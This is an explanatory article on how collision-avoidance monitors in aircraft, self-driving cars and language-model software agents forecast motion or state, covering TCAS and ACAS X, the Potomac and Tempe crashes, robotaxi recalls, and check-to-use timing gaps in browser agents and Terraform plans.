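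Auto GCAS compares a predicted recovery path with stored terrain, so it depends on accurate navigation. If the computed position is wrong by a kilometre, the software checks the wrong terrain. The terrain data also omits other aircraft and any masts built after the survey. Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a separate system, Auto ACAS, to avoid midair collisions.

The aircraft model assumes that the jet can still fly the standard recovery. Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second, and pulls up along a circular arc. In a 5 g pull, 1 g offsets the jet's weight and about 4 g bends its path, so the jet loses about 300 metres before it levels out. If damage limits the pull to 4 g, it loses about 400 metres. A monitor that still assumes 5 g will start the recovery too late unless its margin covers the extra 100 metres. This is the same error as in the car with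 weak brakes, but a healthy fighter's pull-up is much more predictable than a car's grip on an unknown road.

### How TCAS measures danger

In 1986, an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then required the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on large airliners. Midair collision risk has since fallen by 90 percent, partly because of TCAS, according to an FAA presentation cited by The Air Current. The presentation does not separate the effect of TCAS from that of other safety improvements.

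TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance and altitude. It gives pilots two kinds of message. For a traffic advisory, it announces "Traffic, traffic" and marks the other aircraft on a display. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or adjust the vertical speed. If both aircraft have the full system, the two units coordinate their instructions.

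The basic measure of danger is an estimate of the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

τ = r/c

where r is the distance between them and c is the speed at which that distance is shrinking. This is the aviation version of time-to-collision for cars, and it has a similar weakness. Suppose two aircraft are flying almost side by side, a quarter of a nautical mile (about 1,500 feet) apart, and closing at 5 knots. The formula gives 180 seconds. If one turns towards the other and the closing speed rises to 100 knots, the estimate drops to 9 seconds. An alarm set to go off at 20 seconds would leave the pilots less than half the intended time.

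The alarm may also never go off. Suppose both aircraft fly straight at a relative speed v, and they will pass at a distance m after t seconds. Then r² = m² + v²t², and the closing speed is v²t/r, so

τ = t + m²/(v²t)

The second term grows as the aircraft get close to passing, because the distance between them shrinks ever more slowly. τ therefore never falls below 2m/v. If the relative speed is 30 knots and the aircraft pass 0.1 nautical miles (about 600 feet) apart, the lowest value is 24 seconds, so an alarm set at 20 seconds would never go off.

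Adding a distance threshold fixes this. At low altitude, TCAS issues a traffic advisory at about 20 seconds or 0.3 nautical miles, whichever comes first, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Washington collision. In the example, the distance rule triggers the advisory 34 seconds before the aircraft pass. For aircraft on a direct collision course, the distance rule comes first if they are closing at less than 54 knots. At 400 knots, the time rule triggers the advisory while they are still 2.2 nautical miles apart.

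Projecting the current vertical speed forward also causes false alarms. When an aircraft climbs quickly towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft, TCAS may order the upper aircraft to move, even though the climbing pilot intends to level off. The NTSB notes that software improvements have reduced these alerts but not eliminated them.

### The response TCAS needs from pilots

Auto GCAS flies the recovery manoeuvre itself, but TCAS normally depends on a pilot to carry out its instructions. Airline pilots must obey a resolution advisory at once, even if it conflicts with instructions from air traffic control. They may not manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone.

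The NTSB's simulations assumed that pilots responded to a first resolution advisory after five seconds and to a follow-up after three. The safety argument depends partly on these response times, because a correct instruction may come too late for a slower pilot. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to avoid another aircraft by eye, from recognising it to completing the response. An instruction to climb or descend saves time because the pilot doesn't have to find the other aircraft or choose a manoeuvre.

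### How ACAS X replaces the fixed rules

ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, chooses advisories from a table that engineers compute in advance. They start with a probabilistic model of how both aircraft might move over the next few seconds, including how the pilots might respond. They then assign a high cost to a near collision and smaller costs to alerts and changes of instruction. The cost of giving advisory a in situation s is

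Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) min Q(s′, a′)

where C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the minimum is over the advisories available then. A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach to fill in the table. In flight, the software estimates the current situation, looks up the costs and chooses the cheapest advisory.

For example, suppose that a near collision costs 10,000 and an advisory costs 10. If staying silent carries a 0.05 percent chance of a near collision, its expected cost is 5, so the system stays silent. If the chance is 1 percent, silence costs 100. An advisory that reduces the chance to 0.1 percent costs only 20 in total, so the system issues it. (These costs are invented, but the real system makes the same kind of trade between missed failures and false alarms.)

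ACAS X also uses the position and velocity that many aircraft broadcast. In FAA simulations based on real encounters, cited by the NTSB, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20 percent and produced 65 percent fewer alerts than TCAS. ACAS X can account for several possible futures, whereas TCAS projects an aircraft's current motion forward. ACAS X forecasts can still be wrong if pilots behave differently from its model.

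Engineers completed the ACAS Xa standard in 2018, but no aircraft were using it operationally when the NTSB published its report in January 2026. European regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025, and the United States did not require airlines to switch.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On January 29, 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet coming in to land collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, about half a mile from the airport and about 278 feet above sea level. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died.

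The jet's TCAS issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact. It did not issue a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb, because it suppresses all resolution advisories when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet above the ground. The pilots were busy with a turning approach at night, and their training prohibited them from manoeuvring on the traffic advisory alone. They detected the helicopter about one second before impact.

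*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) describes the altitude limit as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts. TCAS as first designed couldn't detect whether another aircraft was on the ground, so aircraft waiting to depart could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft that were landing. The designers suppressed these advisories at low altitude, which also left pilots there without TCAS instructions for avoiding a real collision. Newer transponders can transmit the missing variable, whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody changed the limits.

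For the investigation, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment. It ran each setup at least 100 times with varying measurement errors and counted a near collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Change tested | Reduction in near-collision risk |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
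| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr, a draft version for helicopters, on the Black Hawk, with the jet's altitude limits unchanged | More than 50% |

With its current limits, ACAS Xa would have used its better forecast to give the jet's pilots a traffic advisory eight seconds earlier, which would have helped them look for the helicopter. The system still would not have issued a resolution advisory, an instruction for how to avoid the helicopter.

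The simulations are good evidence that lower limits could have helped in this encounter. But they all start from the same encounter and assume pilots promptly obey every resolution advisory. They also don't show how many unnecessary climbs the lower limits would cause at busy airports. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA first evaluate whether lower limits are feasible for ACAS Xa, and require them only if they prove safe.

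The NTSB lists the limitations of the alerting systems on both aircraft as a contributing factor in the collision, but the altitude limit was not the main cause. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to review the route and act on warnings, and the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to keep their aircraft apart by sight. The helicopter crew also failed to keep visual separation, and the controllers were overloaded. The Army had not made sure that its pilots understood altimeter errors, and the helicopter was flying above the route's maximum altitude.

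Some warnings didn't reach the helicopter crew. The controller told them to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. Software on the crew's tablets could have produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but their helmets couldn't receive the sound, and the NTSB concluded that they were unlikely to have been watching the tablets.

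### What rescue counts can and cannot show

The Auto GCAS rescues show that the whole system can detect a real danger and recover a real aircraft in time. A few of the pilots counted as saved might have pulled up on their own, but the system intervenes so late that they would rarely have had time.

The number of rescues alone doesn't give a success rate, because that also requires the number of crashes the system should have prevented but didn't. Even with 12 rescues and no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 22 percent at 95 percent confidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. To support that figure from rescues alone, the Air Force would need about 149 rescues without a miss.

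The Air Force could publish the missing crash count for aircraft fitted with the system, because crashes leave wreckage. Near misses are harder to count. If the software fails to recognise a mast and the aircraft happens to pass beside it, there may be no alert, damage or report.

Alert counts at Reagan National were similarly misleading because TCAS couldn't issue resolution advisories at the low altitudes where landing jets and helicopters came closest. The most dangerous encounters may therefore not have been counted. Between February 2020 and February 2025, there were 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and the airport ranked an unremarkable 114th of 257.

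Radar records show that commercial airplanes and helicopters came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In some of these encounters, the pilots may have been keeping a safe distance by sight, but the radar data doesn't show what they could see. Still, the records included encounters that TCAS was designed to ignore. The FAA had access to this kind of radar data before the accident but had not used it to track such encounters.

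### Why these systems succeeded

Auto GCAS has an unusually favourable task. Terrain changes little, so an old map is still mostly right. The system has to prevent only one kind of accident, and it does so with one well-tested recovery manoeuvre that uses the fighter's power and agility.

The NASA system for light aircraft that Hook and colleagues tested uses the same approach as the military system, over equally stable terrain, but it raised many false alarms, mostly near airports. This suggests how much the setting matters, though a fair comparison would also need the military system's false-alarm rate.

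TCAS tracks moving objects, but it has other advantages. Most of the aircraft it has to avoid carry transponders, which reply to its queries and report their altitude. Airliners normally fly with plenty of space around them, and a short climb or descent is usually enough to avoid a collision. TCAS offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, however good its forecast.

These systems are also hard to combine because each has a narrow task. A system that monitors only the ground can always pull up, and one that monitors only other aircraft can descend. Near a mountain with another aircraft overhead, those two responses conflict. Kerianne Hobbs, the runtime assurance survey's lead author, told Castrejon that combining safety systems was one of the field's biggest challenges.

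## Crashes and recalls traced to a wrong forecast of motion

The experiments on forecasting people and traffic used simulators and recorded data, and the Auto GCAS figures count only rescues. Evidence about failures on real roads comes mostly from crash investigations and recall reports. In the United States, a company files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when it decides its driving software has a safety defect. Because the companies own the cars, a recall usually means a software update, which they have often installed before they file. Several of these reports trace a crash to a wrong forecast of how another road user would move.

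### The pedestrian in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, but the road was dry and had street lighting. The car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software and a human operator at the wheel, was traveling at about 44 miles per hour. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

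The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, describes how the software forecast motion. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicyclist, a pedestrian or "other". The label suggested a goal, so the software would normally expect a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It then combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. Three rules made this work badly for someone crossing in the middle of a block:

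- When an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.
- An "other" object had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. It counted as an obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could extrapolate from the person's speed, but only while the label stayed "pedestrian".

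The table shows what happened to the woman's label and predicted path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two forecasts above |
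| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. After most changes of label, it treated her as a stationary object again. When it kept a label long enough to collect a few of her positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, although she was walking across it. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer to the right around her, which would have worked if she had stopped. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later there was no room to pass.

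Uber's software forecast the pedestrian's motion using a label for what kind of object she was, and it kept getting that label wrong. A constant-velocity forecast is less sophisticated, but it needs only two positions and no label. It would probably have put her in the car's lane well over 1.2 seconds before the crash, because she was walking steadily across the road.

### Suppressed braking and an inattentive operator

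The software did not brake when it finally predicted a collision. Uber had limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It gave no warning at the start of that second. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision when the second ended, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

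In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres, which was a reasonable concern. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB doesn't report how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

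A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the woman when the software detected the emergency. If the car had started braking at once, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 miles per hour, because the braking would have taken more than a second to reach full strength. Uber later quadrupled the rate at which braking was allowed to build up. At that rate, the car would have hit her at 20 to 25 miles per hour.

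The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. It started to brake 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, so the real system might have done worse. But when Thatcham Research in Britain recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

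The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. It didn't mention the forecast in its statement of probable cause. The operator had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact, most recently from about 6 seconds to 1 second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

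The operator was in effect Uber's backup controller, and the NTSB criticised the company for relying on her. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the automation gets better. Uber rarely reviewed the video from the cameras pointed at its operators, and five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the software's known limits. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they occasionally met people crossing mid-block.

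After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. It removed the one-second delay, let the software brake to soften an impact, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It put a second person back in the car. When Uber ran the crash data through the new software, the system identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That is a large improvement, but Uber ran the test itself on a crash it already knew about. Uber also reported that removing the delay did not increase false alarms, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour.

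### An emergency brake in the middle of a left turn

On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 miles per hour in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path, and a safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a severe front-end collision. But the other car then left the turning lane, went straight, and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

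The safety feature contributed to this crash by stopping the car where the other driver was about to go. Braking is a sound backup manoeuvre only if the car is safe where it stops. Pek and Althoff's plans end with the car stopped in its own lane, but a car that stops halfway through a left turn blocks the oncoming lanes. Passive safety would have allowed that stop, because it only requires the car to be at rest when something hits it.

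The forecast was plausible because the other car was in a turning lane, but less so given the car's speed. At 40 miles per hour, a turn with a radius of 10 metres would need more than 3 g of sideways grip, several times what ordinary tyres provide. The car would first have had to slow to about 20 miles per hour, which takes about 20 metres of hard braking. Cruise does not report the car's distance or whether it was slowing, so it is impossible to tell whether a right turn was still physically possible when the reflexive planner acted.

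Cruise describes the braking as the better of two bad options, chosen before the other driver suddenly changed direction. It also quotes the police report, which found the other driver most at fault. But in describing the safety risk, Cruise acknowledges that the software may not have predicted the other car's path correctly or reacted to it sufficiently. The impact at the rear suggests that the Cruise car had almost cleared the other car's path, but Cruise doesn't say whether its car would have got through without braking hard.

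Cruise describes this as the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. Most of those turns presumably involved no speeding car and no emergency braking. It would be more useful to know how often the reflexive planner braked hard during a left turn and how often that braking helped.

The company first stopped its cars from making such turns and reduced the area where they drove. On July 6, it installed new software on all 80 affected systems and gradually reintroduced the turns. It reports that the new version would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash.

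### The hidden front of a bus

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible link. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that April, the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop ahead. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one, and within a few seconds the bus slowed. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and the rear would move with it, so the car braked too late.

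The back of the bus was visible and slowing down. A much cruder model, which treated the bus as a single box and updated its speed from each new measurement, would probably have predicted its motion better. The two-part model is useful when both parts are visible, because an articulated bus bends as it turns. In this case, it gave more weight to an assumption about the hidden front section than to measurements of the rear.

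Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on January 12, and it installed a fix two days after the crash. The recall covered 300 systems. Cruise reported that the problem would not recur but did not describe what it had changed.

### A towed pickup and a car in a driveway

Two Waymo robotaxis hit the same pickup within minutes of each other in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was driving along a central turning lane and pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. The first Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit it. The tow truck didn't stop, and the second car then hit the pickup too. Both contacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

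Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. The pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following directly behind it. Waymo doesn't state what path its software predicted. A natural guess is that it predicted the pickup would move the way it was pointing, as a vehicle under its own power would, or swing back into line, as a vehicle on a normal tow would.

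The second collision shows that failures in a fleet are not independent, because every car with the same software will make the same wrong forecast in the same situation. One car's crash does not make the next car safer until the company changes the software. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between December 20 and January 12.

The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, blames a forecast more directly than the other filings do, attributing the fault to an "inaccurately confident prediction" about cars that creep out of a driveway and then stop. On April 8, 2025, one of Zoox's empty robotaxis encountered such a car in Las Vegas. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, predicting that the other car would keep going. The other driver stopped to let it pass, and the two cars collided.

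Whether a simplified forecast is conservative depends on how the robotaxi responds to it. Expecting another car to pull out is cautious if the robotaxi brakes, but not if it steers towards the space the other car was expected to leave. The Cruise left turn had the same problem, because assuming the other car would turn was safe only if the Cruise car didn't stop in the path of a car going straight.

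Zoox found that the fault occurred only above 40 miles per hour. The company doesn't explain the threshold, but a faster car needs more room to stop, so it has less chance to correct a bad forecast. Zoox suspended driverless operation, then resumed it only in areas with lower speeds. By April 17, it had updated all 270 affected vehicles.

### Unnecessary braking and a stopped school bus

Wrong forecasts have also caused crashes through false alarms. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test cars that had braked harder than necessary. The first car braked for a cyclist alongside it. In the second, according to Zoox, the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" as a motorcycle passed between lanes of traffic. Zoox argued for months that neither problem was a defect because both were rare and minor. It filed a recall in March 2025, after NHTSA had investigated and Zoox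 had already updated the software.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a wrong forecast that led to traffic violations. Waymo's cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove past while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

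The repair, installed by November 17, 2025, stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that violations continued after the repair. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair on November 6, 2026. According to The Machine Record's entry on the inquiry, most of the reported incidents happened after the repair date. This is weaker evidence against the repair than it may seem, because the period before the repair lasted about three months and the period after it almost a year. Some of the later incidents may also have had a different cause.

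### When the car is wrong about the present

Cruise's best-known recall involved software that misjudged a collision that had just happened. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in the lane next to a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the car's path. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right but still hit her. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that November, explains that the software then chose between staying where it was and pulling over out of traffic. The software classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over with the woman beneath it. Quartz reports that it dragged her 20 feet.

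Pulling over is a reasonable backup manoeuvre after a minor scrape, but its safety depends on the vehicle's state when it starts, and the software had that state wrong. A perfect forecast of everyone else's motion would not have helped. The Simplex proof would not have applied either, because it assumes that the current state is correct.

Cruise's recall covered 950 systems and repaired a fault that had been in the software for two years. With the repair, the car would have remained stationary. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it suspended its driverless fleet.

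On May 8, 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, but didn't touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a car that was stopped or barely moving could lose track of a person lying right next to it. Once the person was no longer in the car's model, nothing in the model prevented the car from setting off.

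### What the cases have in common

In the crashes in Tempe, Phoenix and Las Vegas, and in Cruise's collisions with the oncoming car and the bus, the software was tracking the other road user or at least predicting their motion. Detecting them from further away would not have been enough to prevent the collisions. In Tempe, the software had more than five seconds before impact, but its forecast was wrong for most of that time.

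Most of these forecasts also assumed that an object would move as its type normally does. For example, they assumed that vehicles follow lanes, cars in a turning lane turn, and the back of a bus follows the front. Such assumptions make forecasts more accurate on average, and a prediction benchmark would show that improvement. But they fail when a person is labelled as a vehicle or a driver ignores the lane markings. In Tempe and in the bus crash, the sensors were already collecting measurements that contradicted the forecast.

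A second check that used different assumptions might have helped. The clearest evidence is from Tempe, where Uber had switched off such a check in the Volvo. The recall reports contain little information about whether the other cars had an independent emergency brake and, if so, why it didn't prevent the crash.

These cases don't show how common such failures are, because they were selected for having a wrong forecast. Many recent recalls had other causes. In 2026, Waymo recalled software over flooded roads (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*) and freeway construction zones (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*). Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns heavy smoke at emergency scenes. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes two more Waymo recalls that November, involving closed freeway lanes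 and manual traffic control.

### The limits of case reports

The companies write the recall reports themselves and choose what to include. Cruise marked the cause of the defect "not reported" in its form for the bus crash, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), and Waymo did the same for the towed pickup. In its account of the October 2023 crash, Cruise mentions that the car pulled the pedestrian forward but gives neither the distance nor her injuries. The companies also tend to call the circumstances rare and their reports voluntary, even when NHTSA had suggested filing one, as with the Cruise left turn.

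*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), from the self-driving company Avride, covers 223 test cars that could move into an adjacent lane without yielding to a vehicle there. Avride attributes this to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", which is too vague to classify. The software may have failed to detect the other vehicle, mispredicted its motion, or planned badly despite a correct forecast, and each fault would need a different repair.

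The Tempe investigation is much more informative because the NTSB, an independent agency, ran it and published the sequence of events to a tenth of a second. But the NTSB depended on Uber for the recorded data and for the simulation of the repaired software, and its technical group included a representative from Uber and one from Volvo.

These reports also don't count how often the same forecast was right or the same emergency brake prevented a crash. If a company responds to one bad intervention by making its software less ready to brake, the new version could avoid that crash but cause others, and testing it only on the original crash would not reveal this. The reports also don't compare the software with human drivers in the same situations, who might also have misjudged the speeding car or the pickup on tow.

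Near misses are mostly absent from crash and recall records. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, but if a car misjudges a pedestrian's path and passes a foot behind them, the only record may be in the company's own logs. After NHTSA cited 21 incidents and asked for more information, Avride reviewed its records of near misses and operator takeovers, but its recall report doesn't say how many near misses it found. Estimating how often forecasts fail would require such records from several companies, along with the distance driven and the wrong forecasts that had no consequences.

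## Software agents that act after the checked state has changed

A software agent is a program in which a language model reads web pages, files or accounts and chooses actions, such as clicking a button or paying a bill. It often takes one reading and then spends several seconds choosing what to do. A self-driving car, by contrast, measures its surroundings many times a second, so its software can use new measurements to correct a wrong forecast. If the agent's model checks a safety condition, it checks the state at the last reading. The result is still valid when the agent acts only if nothing relevant has changed since then, so relying on it requires a frozen-environment assumption.

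Computer scientists call the interval between checking a state and acting on it the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a $300 bill if that leaves at least $200 in the account. The agent reads a balance of $600, and the model takes 10 seconds to calculate that $300 will remain and to prepare the payment. After four seconds, a $150 direct debit leaves the account. The agent then pays the bill, leaving $150. The model's arithmetic was correct, but the balance it used had been out of date for six seconds.

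A change during the gap does harm only if it affects the action. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, express this with two conditions:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the state at the check, s_u is the state at the moment of use, and Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. A new advertisement at the bottom of a page meets only the first condition. On the Forbes home page, the researchers recorded an advertisement that loaded late and covered part of the area a reader would click. A click there could then open the advertisement, so both conditions held.

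Nobody has to interfere for this to happen. If a page changes at random moments, r times per second on average, the chance of at least one change during a gap of g seconds is

1 − e^(−rg)

If a page changes once a minute on average and an agent acts 10 seconds after the monitor checks it, the chance that the page has changed in between is 15 percent for each action and 96 percent for at least one of 20 actions. For an account with ten transactions a day and the same 10-second gap, the chance is about 1 in 860 per action.

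The gap can also span many steps. Agents usually keep earlier readings in their context, the text that the model receives each time it chooses an action. According to *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent may treat an old reading as current long after the file or record has changed. The paper proposes software that records the source of each reading, monitors those sources, and updates or flags outdated readings.

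### How common the gap is

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for tasks where state could change between an agent's check and a later action that relies on it. They used AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software. From its 97 tasks, they removed those designed to test malicious instructions and those that needed only one tool call, which left 66. They then traced the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand. In 56 of the 66, a later call relied on data from an earlier call still being accurate. The pattern is therefore common in these everyday tasks, but the study's count doesn't measure how often it causes errors.

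They tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans with a gap. The number of plans with one fell from 55 to 53.
- Stopping the agent when it was about to make a risky pair of calls. GPT-4o had labelled the risky pairs in advance from the tools' descriptions. This monitor caught 25 percent of the risky cases in the correct sequences and 14 percent in the sequences the agent planned itself.
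- Fusing two calls into one tool, so that the model doesn't have to run in between. In the messaging environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three together, the share of executed runs with a gap fell from 12 to 8 percent. Out of 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which could easily be chance. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why only 12 percent of executed runs had a gap when 55 of the 66 plans did.

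The shorter gap is the more convincing result, falling from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds in the combined test. But when two calls are fused, the model can't consider the result of the first before the second runs. Fusing therefore suits a condition that a program can test, such as a minimum balance, better than one that needs judgement, such as whether an email sounds urgent.

### Ten browser agents on changing pages

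Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser. They used nine pages of their own, which changed on a schedule while the model was choosing an action, and five real websites. The real sites changed in ordinary ways, with promotions rotating on eBay and Amazon, prices updating on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and several people editing the same Google Sheet.

Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases, and the other three failed in nine. Most of the seven click at a position on the screen, whereas the other three select a button or link by its identity in the page's code. Their clicks therefore follow a button that moves, and fail harmlessly if it disappears. Selecting by identity doesn't help if only the price beside the button changes, or if a one-time password expires. The researchers chose all 14 cases because something relevant changes, so these are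 not failure rates for ordinary browsing.

One defence records page changes while the model is choosing an action. One browser feature reports when elements appear or disappear, when text changes, and when certain attributes change, such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled. Another reports changes in the size of visible elements. Immediately before acting, the software checks the record. If there are no changes, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

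The researchers added this defence to a sample agent published by OpenAI and ran each case ten times. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the defence, even when a prompt told it to be careful about page updates, and in none with it. The model typically took 5 to 15 seconds to make a single decision. The defence left about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the action, and added less than 0.05 seconds to each cycle. In a further 2,000 runs, the researchers timed the page change to fall close to the expected moment of action, and the defence missed five of those changes.

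A defence that cancelled every action would also have had no failures in the 14 cases. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can cause unnecessary interruptions, but they don't measure how often. If a share price on the page updates every few seconds, the page will change during almost every 10-second decision, so the agent could hardly act.

The defence can also miss changes because it monitors only the browser's copy of the page. If the bank's page still shows $600 after the direct debit, the defence records no change and the payment goes ahead.

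### Dry runs and saved plans

The gap between check and action is longer for a dry run, a preview of what a command would do, because a person may take hours or days to approve it. With HashiCorp's Terraform, for example, engineers describe the servers, databases and networks they want, and the tool creates or changes them to match. Its plan command reads the existing objects, compares them with the description and lists the changes Terraform would make. HashiCorp's documentation page *terraform plan command* warns that other changes made in the meantime can alter the final effect, and advises engineers to check the final plan again before applying it.

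Engineers can also save a plan to a file and apply exactly that plan later. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the file includes the description, the state before the change, and the versions of the software that produced the plan. When an engineer applies the file, Terraform carries out the plan without an approval prompt.

Before applying a saved plan, Terraform checks whether the plan is out of date. It keeps its own record of the infrastructure, and each new snapshot of that record gets a higher serial number. According to an answer on HashiCorp's forum in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the saved plan contains the serial number of the snapshot it was based on and an identifier for that series of snapshots. Terraform will not apply the plan unless both match the latest snapshot.

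This check compares two versions of Terraform's own record, so it can't detect a change that never reached the record. Suppose an engineer saves a plan on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague changes a firewall by hand on the cloud provider's website. On Wednesday the serial number is still the same, so Terraform accepts the plan. According to KodeKloud course notes, applying a saved plan does not refresh the real-world state first, and may fail if the infrastructure has changed. A failure would at least alert somebody, but if the provider accepts the plan's changes, they take effect alongside a firewall change that nobody considered when approving the plan.

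The check can also raise false alarms. According to another forum answer, in *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, Terraform can reject a plan as stale even when nothing meaningful has changed, because it only tests whether the snapshots are identical.

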